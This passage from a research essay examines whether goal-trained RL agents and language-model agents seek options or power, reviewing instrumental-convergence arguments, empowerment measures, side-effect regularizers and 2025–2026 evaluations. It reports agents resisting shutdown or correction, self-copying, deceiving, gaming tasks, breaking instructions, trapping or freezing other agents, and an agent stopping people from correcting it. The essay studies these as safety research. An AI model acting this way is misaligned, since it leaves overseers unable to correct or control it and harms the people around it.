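We might try to create such a reason by giving the agent an uncertain task, for example by averaging the codes of the four goals to get (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Entering $g_1$ then scores 2.25 and going to the hub scores 2.025, so the agent takes the direct door. Averaging the codes averages the rewards, so the task becomes "reach any room", and the nearest room is best. Touati and Ollivier saw this in practice when they added the codes of two goals in a maze and the agent went to the closer one. Going to the closer goal is right if either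 will do, but wrong if somebody wants a particular one and will say which later.

An agent that expects to learn its goal after the first step should instead average each action's scores over the possible codes, which again favors the hub. The model contains all the numbers for this calculation, but its policy performs a different one:

| First step from the start | Average of the scores for four goals | Score for the average code |
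|---|---|---|
| enter $g_1$ | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| go to the hub | 8.1 | 2.025 |

With a code of zero, every action has the same score. Touati and Ollivier treat this as the uniform policy, which picks actions at random. On the rooms map, an agent that chose its exits at random would go to the hub a third of the time and reach a room within two steps.

Bagatella and colleagues make this randomness part of the design. Their agents earn a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the length of the code determines how much the task outweighs the bonus. A code of zero leaves only the bonus. It depends on the agent's actions rather than their outcomes, so it favors a state with more options only if the agent has more actions there. If the agent has the same four actions everywhere, it can choose among them just as randomly in a room as at the hub, so it has no reason to prefer either. If its only actions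 were the available exits (three at the start, four at the hub and one in each room), the bonus would favor the hub, and the agent would go there 64% of the time instead of 33%.

Their method is meant to cover objectives that no reward function can express, such as spreading visits evenly over the world. Its policies include random ones, so after training they can search the codes for one that does well on the new objective. They prove that if training is exact, a nearly optimal code exists for any differentiable function of the agent's visits, though the search may not find it.

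An agent can prefer options without this extension, because $\bar V(s)$ can itself serve as a reward function. Suppose the reward is 9 for each step at the hub and 2.5 for each step in a room. Going to the hub is then worth 28.35 and entering a room directly is worth 22.5, so the agent takes the detour to the hub. This requires a fifth number in the agent's vectors. The four-number version gives the hub a vector of zeros, so the reward at the hub disappears from the code and the agent enters the nearest room. A designer can therefore get an option-seeking policy from such a model just by specifying this reward function, provided the features represent the places where the options are.

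### Learning the task along the way

In all these systems, somebody specifies the reward before the agent moves. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent, MetaBFM, gets several attempts at a task and has to work out the reward function from the rewards it receives. This is the usual setting of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt to new tasks from experience. The agent is uncertain about its task while it acts, so we can ask whether this uncertainty gives it a reason to keep its options open.

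MetaBFM's policy combines two kinds of value:

$$(1-\alpha)\,F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\,Q_R(s,a)$$

(The notation here is simplified, and the paper's version of $F$ comes from a related method.) With $\alpha = 0$, the agent acts as if its current guess of the code were the real task. The guess comes from OpTI-BFM, an existing method that tracks which reward functions fit the rewards so far and optimistically picks a code from among them. On the rooms map, if the agent knew only that its goal was one of the four rooms, its most optimistic first guess would be $g_1$ or $g_2$, since those are worth 9 and the other two are worth 8.1, so it would take a direct door.

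With $\alpha = 1$, the agent follows $Q_R$, and a second setting can make $Q_R$ favour curiosity or the rewards of the training tasks. The curiosity setting rewards the agent for surprising transitions and for reaching states that are new within the current series of attempts. In a simulated tabletop world, a robot arm with this setting reached new areas in each attempt, while an arm that followed the training rewards mostly repeated its first attempt. In a grid with sparse rewards, agents that explored first and then switched to their best guess did better than those that followed their best guess throughout. But the curiosity setting rewards a new state equally whether it is a dead end or leads to many others.

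The reward-following setting comes closest to giving the agent an incentive to keep its options open. During training, the agent doesn't see the reward function and is rewarded for its total over several attempts, so it has to choose actions that suit many possible tasks. Whether this favors the hub depends on how the agent finds out its task. If it can identify the goal only by entering the right room, and every attempt restarts at the beginning, it should try $g_1$ and $g_2$ first because they are nearer. If a sign at the hub names the goal, the agent should go to the hub first. Grigsby and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these cases.

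They did train a humanoid to follow motions under random wind and gravity, with no way to tell which conditions it was in. It had to pick one action for many possible situations, which can make flexibility worthwhile. Its tracking error was 132.7, compared with 117.2 for an agent trained without the disturbances. When they added a network that inferred the conditions from recent experience, the error fell to 121.5. Keeping options open helps little in a tracking task, so these results mainly show that not knowing the conditions makes tracking worse.

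MetaBFM's guesses were most useful for unfamiliar rewards. After training only on a reward for walking, a simulated walker could learn to crouch or walk backwards by inferring the code, while ordinary meta-reinforcement learning failed. On five new manipulation tasks, neither setting worked. The agent could still find hidden goals in those environments, and its success at this kept improving well beyond the two attempts it had in training. It did this by narrowing down its guess, and at each step it acted only on that guess.

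## Is option-seeking a default product of training on many goals?

In the examples so far, agents kept their options open when a designer rewarded them for it or when a goal might arrive later. Some people expect more than this. They think that an agent trained on enough different goals will come to prefer having options even if nothing in its training calls for it. The argument has four premises:

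1. To do well on many goals, an agent has to get good at reaching the intermediate states that lie on the way to many of them.
2. These shared states are states with many options.
3. Training therefore reinforces going to states with many options.
4. What training reinforces becomes a preference that outlasts the particular goal.

If all four are true, an agent trained on the rooms map should go to the hub even when its goal is $g_1$, because it has learned a preference for being there.

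### Shared states and states with many options

The idea that different goals share intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article from around 2016, compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. Their products have almost nothing in common, but both agents need an efficient way to move energy around. Different goals share intermediate steps in any world with bottlenecks, such as doorways, but not in Capdepuy's world, where the agent can jump to any position in one step.

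The article adds that a step has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Someone could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket, but few people would if another seller charged $400. Similarly, an agent with the goal $g_1$ could get there through the hub, but it has a better option.

Shared states also don't need to have many options. Suppose we add a one-way passage between the start and the hub. Every trip to $g_3$ or $g_4$ now goes through the passage, so the agent gets very good at entering it, but the passage has only one exit, so its one-step empowerment is zero. Over two steps, the agent can reach all four rooms from there. The premise is therefore false of the passage over one step but true over two.

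A deeper problem is that there may be no single answer to which state has more options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, almost any agent would choose it and accept some loss or risk to get it.

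Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices unless we know something about the agent's goals. His proof compares two kinds of control, which we can adapt to the four rooms. Suppose one machine lets the agent rule out a room, then sends the agent to one of the other three at random. Another lets the agent choose a room to favor, then sends the agent there half of the time and to each of the other rooms a sixth of the time.

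| | Rule out one room | Favor one room |
|---|---|---|
| chance of success if the agent wants one particular room | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| chance of success if the agent wants to avoid one particular room | 1 | 5/6 |
| empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

The machine that rules out rooms gives an agent more empowerment, but an agent trained to reach rooms does better with the other machine. So training would reinforce going to the machine that gives it less empowerment.

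In goal-conditioned training we know the goals, so a defender of the argument could use the goal prior to rank all states by their average goal value. The premise holds if "many options" means a high average goal value, but the argument then no longer predicts that agents will seek options that none of their training goals use.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is strongest for agents that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, since hardly any goal is easier to achieve without it. He expects the prediction to be much less informative where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful agents fall far short of near-absolute power. His agents know their own goals, even though the person predicting their behavior doesn't. So, as with Turner and colleagues' theorem, their choices don't show that they want options for their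 own sake.

### From a useful step to a preference

Even if training does reinforce going to the hub, the agent need not come to prefer it. *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with plane passengers. They all have tickets, but it would be strange to conclude that they have a drive to buy tickets and would buy one even if they had nowhere to go.

The article allows an exception. For a long time, natural selection shaped our ancestors as creatures that repeated whatever had worked, before they could plan very far ahead. One result is that people are curious even when the knowledge has no use. Agents trained by trial and error are more like these ancestors than like a traveller buying a ticket. So although the ticket example shows that a separate preference for options isn't necessary, training could still produce one.

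Some people who think option-seeking is a default product of training on many goals rely heavily on the example of humans. They argue that an animal can't plan its whole life around having offspring many years later, so a general drive towards more options would be a useful substitute. Curiosity, ambition and the wish for money all look like forms of this drive. They add that over a long enough horizon, the best early plans for nearly all goals look much the same.

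Critics answer that a baby can't work out which actions will increase its options. Babies must have evolved something simpler, such as a fear of heights, which keeps options open only because falls tend to remove them. People also come to like money because they have used it to get other things. Neither explanation requires a drive towards options as such, and the simpler drives can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Defenders reply that a baby learns to control its limbs through a general learning process, which could also teach it to influence its parents.

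This dispute is hard to settle from human behavior, because both accounts predict much the same behavior in familiar settings. Whichever side is right, humans are a poor model for ordinary goal training. People don't know what they will need next year, and the world doesn't reset after each task. As we saw earlier, an agent has reason to keep its options open when it learns its goals late and its world persists. People may therefore like to keep their options open because of those conditions, not because they have many goals.

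### How a network could learn the habit

A neural network might learn to go to the hub for every goal, even though the hub is the best first step for only half of them. Suppose a network on the rooms map has learned to choose the right door at the hub but doesn't yet use the goal to choose its first step. Like an agent that is told its goal only after the first step, this network does best by going to the hub, so training would teach it to go there every time.

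Also using the goal at the start would raise the average only from 0.81 to 0.855, so the network might be slow to learn to do it. If training ended too soon, or the network were too small, the agent would keep taking the detour for $g_1$. This prediction comes from a very simple map, but it gives the default argument a possible mechanism. It also suggests that the preference would fade with further training.

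The result could still reflect only a habit of going to one location. If we moved the hub to a different part of the map, an agent with that habit would go to the old location, but an option-seeking agent would look for the new one.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the best example of an agent that kept taking a useful step after it had served its purpose. The agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests. So reinforcement can turn a means into something the agent pursues for its own sake. But this agent had only one task, which gave it little opportunity to learn that keys matter only when there is a chest to open. An agent with many goals would sometimes have to leave keys alone, and training would penalize it for collecting them in those cases.

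Thorstad makes a similar reply. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments. He also points out that current language models can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and that GPT-4o rejected the strategy when he suggested it. This is only limited evidence of how a model would behave, since a model that can explain a mistake may still make it when acting.

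### Goals that training leaves open

Another argument for the default claim doesn't depend on habits. Training tests an agent's behavior only in the situations it meets. Many reward functions fit that behavior equally well, and they may disagree completely about places the agent has never been. Suppose the agent ends up acting on one of these functions, chosen at random, and then enters a new building. It can go into a closet or into a hall that leads to three rooms, and once it enters the closet or any of the rooms, it can't leave.

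Training doesn't determine which of the four places is best, so the swapping argument behind Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to the functions that fit the training. Most of these functions favor one of the three rooms, so a sufficiently patient agent will usually choose the hall. If we replace the closet with shutdown, then by the same argument we should expect most such agents to avoid shutdown in new situations.

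The weak point is the assumption that the reward function is picked at random from all those that fit the training. In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and to look for cheese once it was nearby. The assumption of a random pick would probably not have predicted this. The agent followed features that had accompanied reward in training.

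Goal-conditioned training also narrows the possibilities, because the agent has learned across many goals that it earns reward for reaching whichever goal it receives as input. If this carries over to the new building, the agent's next goal determines which room is best.

Thorstad objects more generally to arguments that count reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. We could list many more crimes he might commit against her, and most ways of reassigning his values among these outcomes would make him prefer a crime to helping her. But listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The reassigned values belong to other possible agents, and we need a further reason to think that training could easily have produced those agents.

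He makes the same point with an example he calls Dreamland, in which shutdown is not a single state but a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions favor Dreamland because it contains more possible outcomes. If so, we could make agents safe just by giving them access to Dreamland. But if a capable agent would treat all these states as one, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

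A defender can accept this and count only outcomes that the agent has learned to treat differently. In goal-conditioned training, an agent has reason to tell Dreamland states apart if it has often received different ones as goals, but not if it has never received any. The prediction then depends on what the agent trained on, as Thorstad argues.

The claim Thorstad mainly disputes is also much stronger than the claim about options. He doubts that agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. As an example, he notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank for it. He accepts that capable agents, like people, might value their options and sometimes act to preserve them. His criticisms of the counting arguments also weaken the case for a mild preference for keeping options open, but they don't rule it out.

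### When a language model learns its goal

Agents have been trained on a wide range of goals before. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on a huge variety of games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, and gave each agent its goal as an input from the start. In unfamiliar games, the agents often tried things out until they met the goal. Such trial and error is useful for many different goals, but the agents were using it to achieve the one they had.

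For an agent built on a language model, the goal is usually a request in the prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of training, the model gets a math or programming problem and a program checks its answer. This closely resembles ordinary goal training, because the goal is given at the start and nothing carries over to the next problem. According to the earlier timing calculations, such training gives the model no incentive to take other goals into account.

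In real work, though, a user may make a follow-up request, the agent may work in a folder that lasts for weeks, and instructions can be vague. An agent asked to clean up a folder doesn't know which files the user will want later, so it does better to archive the old ones than to delete them. If training hardly discounts later rewards, even a small chance of another request could justify some extra work to keep the files.

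As with the second goal earlier, this incentive affects what the model learns only if its training also scores later requests. A model trained on single, separate problems may archive the files anyway, because it has read a lot of text by people who keep backups. A language model can pick up habits that none of its goals required, just as the humanoid moved naturally because it imitated recordings.

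### What happens during training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such tendencies at 16 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. At each stage, they gave it the same 76 prompts about behavior such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and used a second model to judge whether its answers contained reasoning of this kind.

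| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| after imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| after learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| final model | 11.8% |

The rise and fall looks a bit like the habit the rooms map predicts, but the rise is weak evidence. More than half of it came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also a single measurement, with 34.2% before it at step 175 and 38.2% after it at step 275, and the two judging models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak.

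The later decline is more convincing. It continued over several stages, and a larger version of the model also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But the researchers cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning continues, so the limit may have cut off some late answers before the relevant part. The test also measured what the model wrote about these situations, not what it did in them. The results don't support the idea that more training on separate problems steadily increases such tendencies.

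### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much influence these agents have over their surroundings. Their version of effective empowerment is the information that an agent's next action $A$ carries about a later state $S_+$, averaged over the states the agent visits:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[I(A; S_+ \mid S = s)\right]$$

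Many different sentences can describe the same state, so a method that counts sentences would treat each wording as a separate state. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, instead turns observations and actions into vectors. It then learns to score possible futures with and without the action as an input. Its estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

In a text-based grid game and a text-based version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both small enough to calculate the exact values, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Rewording the observations made direct counting much less accurate. EELMA worked well despite the rewording in the grid, but its results for the puzzle were mixed. In one comparison, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295.

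The researchers then compared empowerment with how well agents did on realistic tasks. On three of four simulated websites, the rank correlation across four models was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could already move around the site easily and the hard part was reasoning about prices. When the researchers pooled all the websites, the correlation was only 0.39.

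In an airline customer service test, larger models had more empowerment and more success. In a retail version, where success rates were only 3–7%, the smaller models had more empowerment. They made many different invalid requests and got many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, also had fairly high empowerment on a copy of Reddit while doing badly at its tasks. In 43 of 106 attempts, it left the test site for outside pages, often on the real Reddit.

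The closest thing to a test of option-seeking involved a login page. The agent had to find a username and password and type them in before it could work on its task. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Typing a valid password had an estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so the difference is more informative than the values. EELMA detected a step that opened up many options without anyone labelling it. But the agent needed to log in to do its task, so the result doesn't show that it valued the access.

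Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power. Their measure tracks how effectively an agent steers, as they intended, and on the rooms map it would even rank a direct agent above one that seeks options. This comparison counts only information about the final room and only steps where the agent has a choice. An agent that always goes to the hub reveals nothing with its first step and 2 bits with its second, for an average of 1 bit per choice. An agent that takes the direct doors whenever possible also reveals 2 bits per attempt, but it makes only 1.5 choices on average, so it scores 1.33.

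### Power that the task doesn't need

Several tests from 2026 come closer to separating a preference from competence. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) made language models the administrators of a simulated Linux system. They counted only behavior that went beyond what the task required, such as acquiring extra resources or resisting termination. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated rates from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time they told models to seek power, so the low rates don't seem to result from missing obvious cases. Gaming the task and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems.

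*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for cases in which agents violated instructions in order to do something more useful for certain goals. The adjusted rate was 5.1% (86 of 1,680 samples). The eight versions of the test varied how clear the instructions were and how useful the forbidden behavior was, among other things. This design suits the question here because behavior that disappears when it stops being useful is probably a means to an end. By contrast, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines power-seeking as a sub-goal that a system adopts to better achieve its assigned objective, so a model that fits the definition need not seek power for its own sake.

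These rates are hard to relate to the default argument. Developers train released models to follow instructions and behave safely, which may suppress a tendency that goal training would otherwise produce. The tests are also designed to detect worrying behavior, so they might miss an agent that merely preferred to keep a few extra files.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A better test would train agents from scratch in the same environment, on the same goals and for the same number of steps. Only two things would vary: when the agent sees its goal, and whether the world persists after the agent reaches it. The map would need some rooms with two entrances, one of which locks behind the agent, so that its way of reaching one goal could affect the next. The timing calculations predict the following incentives:

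| | The world resets after each goal | The world persists |
|---|---|---|
| goal visible from the start | no reason to keep other options | reason to leave exits open on arrival |
| goal visible only after a delay | reason to go to the hub first | both reasons |

After training, the researchers would put every agent on the map without a goal. The agents in the top left cell are the important group, because nothing in their training gave them a reason to prefer the hub. If the default argument is right, even these agents will prefer it.

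Going from the start to the hub would suggest a preference for options only if the agent did it clearly more than half of the time. An agent that picks its exits at random goes there a third of the time, and one that treats a missing goal as a random room goes there half of the time, because that is how often it needed the hub in training. The blank input should also be familiar to every group, for example from a few unrewarded attempts during training, because a network may do almost anything with an input it has never seen.

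Testing the agents on new maps with the hub in a different place would distinguish a preference for options from a habit. Some of these maps should include a useless dial, to show whether the agent seeks all options or only those that have served its goals. The researchers could then give every agent the goal $g_1$ from the start and gradually lengthen the route through the hub. The length at which an agent stops taking that route would measure how much reward it will give up for options. If agents from the delayed group still took the detour, that would show that a preference can outlast the incentive that produced it. The default argument would be right if agents from the top left cell also took it, even after long training and on new maps.

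A version for language models could train them on programming tasks. Some models would see the request at once and others only after a few steps of preparation, and files would carry over to the next request for some models but not others. Researchers could then test each model by leaving it in a folder without a request, or by giving it a request that is quickest to complete by deleting something. They would also have to test the model before this training, since it may already have learned from human text to keep backups.

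## Is keeping options open protective or harmful?

An agent that archives old files instead of deleting them protects its user's options as well as its own. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed rewarding agents for keeping options open. They hope this will prevent side effects, meaning damage an agent does because its reward doesn't depend on the thing it damages. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way.

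### A reward for later tasks

Side effects matter partly because we may want the agent to do something else later in the same place, and a broken vase can't hold flowers. From this idea, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive an extra reward that they add to the one for the present task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

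Each later task $i$ is to reach one particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state from $s$. Every state is equally likely to be the goal, so the sum is the average goal value with every state as a goal. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if the task could end at any step. The weight $\beta$ is the largest that still lets the agent complete its current task.

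On the rooms map with $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum is 0.89 at the start, 0.77 at the hub and 0.17 in a room. The sum is now higher at the start than at the hub because the start is one of the goals, and an agent that leaves it can't return. With this extra reward, an agent with the goal $g_1$ would go through the hub if $\beta$ were above about 1.67.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in small grids. In one, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase. In another, the agent can get past a box fastest by pushing it into a corner, where it stays stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. Two more grids have coins to collect among boxes that the agent can jam against walls. For comparison, some agents earned a reward for being able to return to their starting state. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. Its last column counts a different kind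 of unwanted behavior.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| being able to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| later tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| later tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| later tasks, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| later tasks with a baseline, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.05 |

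The reward for being able to return fails when the task requires an irreversible step. Every way past the box makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses this reward whichever way it goes, and it takes the quickest one. The later-task reward still distinguishes a movable box from a jammed one.

The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The network version learns the same kind of value function as many goal-conditioned agents, so a designer who has trained such an agent may already have most of what this safety measure requires. However, the network prevented side effects less reliably than the exact method.

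### Taking the sushi

In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. An agent without the extra reward walks to its goal and leaves the dish alone. The exact later-task agent goes out of its way to take the dish off the belt, because some later tasks need it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default course of events for a reason other than the current task.

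The same incentive can produce both the protection and the interference. Suppose an agent at the hub of the rooms map is about to receive one of the four rooms as its goal, and a person is about to lock $g_4$ permanently. If the agent does nothing, its average goal value falls from 0.9 to 0.675. If it can stop the person by spending one step at the hub, it can expect 0.81, so it does better by stopping them. For the same reason, it would avoid locking $g_4$ by accident.

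To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state $s$ with a state $s'$, the one the world would be in if the agent had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. In a deterministic world, the value of each later task becomes

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

The agent now gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been by default. The person would have eaten the sushi, so tasks that need the sushi no longer count. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline policy then maximizes the extra reward in any deterministic world, so the extra reward alone gives the agent no reason to do anything else. In the tests, using the baseline nearly eliminated interference without increasing side effects.

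Comparing the agent with a do-nothing baseline has several drawbacks. Somebody has to specify that baseline, and it isn't always clear what doing nothing means for a particular agent. In a random world, the comparison should use the same chance events. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the baseline should be what would have happened on that particular visit, which is hard to know outside a simulator. The agent also loses any reason to prevent accidents it didn't cause.

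The agent may also undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each step with doing nothing from the previous step avoids this, but then an agent that has opened a door to go shopping has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase inside. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviews such methods and finds that the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty are all difficult to choose in practice.

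Empowerment would not be an easy replacement. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing it would also have reason to interfere. Penalizing losses of empowerment would miss some damage, because an agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before.

### A correction that may never come

Preserving options is the right policy for an agent if its designer will correct its objective later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that has a probability $p$ of learning its true reward function at each step. They prove that, until then, it should act as if its reward were

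$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[R(s)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)\right]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The agent balances the average reward it can collect now against how well it could pursue the true reward once it learns it. This extends the late goal on the rooms map to rewards of any kind, and the later-task reward without a baseline is roughly a special case.

They also tested attainable utility preservation, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen rewards. In a grid with a box, they scored agents as if a correction came after 10 steps. The penalized agent did better than an ordinary one for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In a grid where the agent had to avoid a walking person, it did better for only 493, so the benefit depends on the environment.

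The proof assumes that the agent can't affect when the correction arrives. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent sharing its world with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. An agent might also move so far away that nobody can easily reach it.

### The only key

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both the later-task reward and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. Protecting these options also helps people when they need the same things as the agent, such as an intact vase, but it can hurt them when either they or the agent can have something, but not both.

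Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for what others can still do. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

The value functions $V$ can belong to other agents with different abilities, and $\alpha_2$ sets the weight the agent gives them. In one test, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. Because they worked at the same time, the first agent's reward included a share $\alpha_2$ of the other's reward as the other earned it.

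| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the other agent gains 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the other's points a weight just above 1/90. An agent that valued only its own later tasks might keep the key in case it needed it again.

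The weights can also lead the agent to protect one party at another's expense. In another example, the shortest route to the exit runs through a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points when anyone takes it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know what others value and to compare rewards on different scales. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also includes everybody's options, combining them into a single objective from which it aims to derive properties such as accepting correction.

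### Competition without opposed goals

We might expect agents with unrelated goals to leave each other alone. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tested this by calculating POWER (average optimal value) in a maze of 31 squares. For a single agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.01$, POWER was highest at the junctions, where the agent could reach the most squares in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, POWER was highest at central squares, because the agent could benefit from rewards anywhere in the maze.

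They then added a second agent. The first agent, representing a person, learned a policy for each of many random reward functions while the second moved at random. They froze these policies and trained the second agent, representing an AI, to do as well as possible against them. The agents' rewards were independent, but their POWER was negatively correlated across positions:

| | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
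|---|---|---|
| short horizon ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| long horizon ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both did worse when they stood next to each other, but it increased the conflict between far-sighted agents because the AI could trap the person in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest where it could do this. The effect appeared fairly abruptly as $\gamma$ rose above 0.9.

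The conflict in the left column depends on how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. They gave every pair of positions its own random reward, so each agent's reward changed whenever the other moved. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own square, agents that could pass through each other would not have affected each other, and the correlation would have been zero. Training against a frozen person also favors the AI. Harris and Suo describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study.

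Agents that maximize empowerment don't always compete. Salge and colleagues describe some situations where one agent can gain only at another's expense, and others where selfish agents all end up with high empowerment. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, found both outcomes with two motorized pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. A much stronger agent swung its pendulum upright and held the other down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, though each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. When one agent maximized the other's empowerment instead of its own, it could lift a partner too weak to get upright alone.

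### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also limit some people while keeping another person's options open. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander in 5-by-5 grids. The user and the bystander walked to goals, each of which moved when it was reached, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

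They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Helps with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
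| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would also score about 50%. The figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect, but 96% is strong evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, which may have removed the reason to freeze it. So in this test, helping with one goal did more harm than keeping the user's options open.

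In one of the worst layouts for the bystander, an empowerment-maximizing assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it wouldn't have helped the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts with a key. The original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

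A preference for keeping options open can stop an agent from breaking a vase it may need later, but it can also lead the agent to keep the only key or block the only corridor. Adding a second key could remove the conflict over the key without changing the agent's reward.
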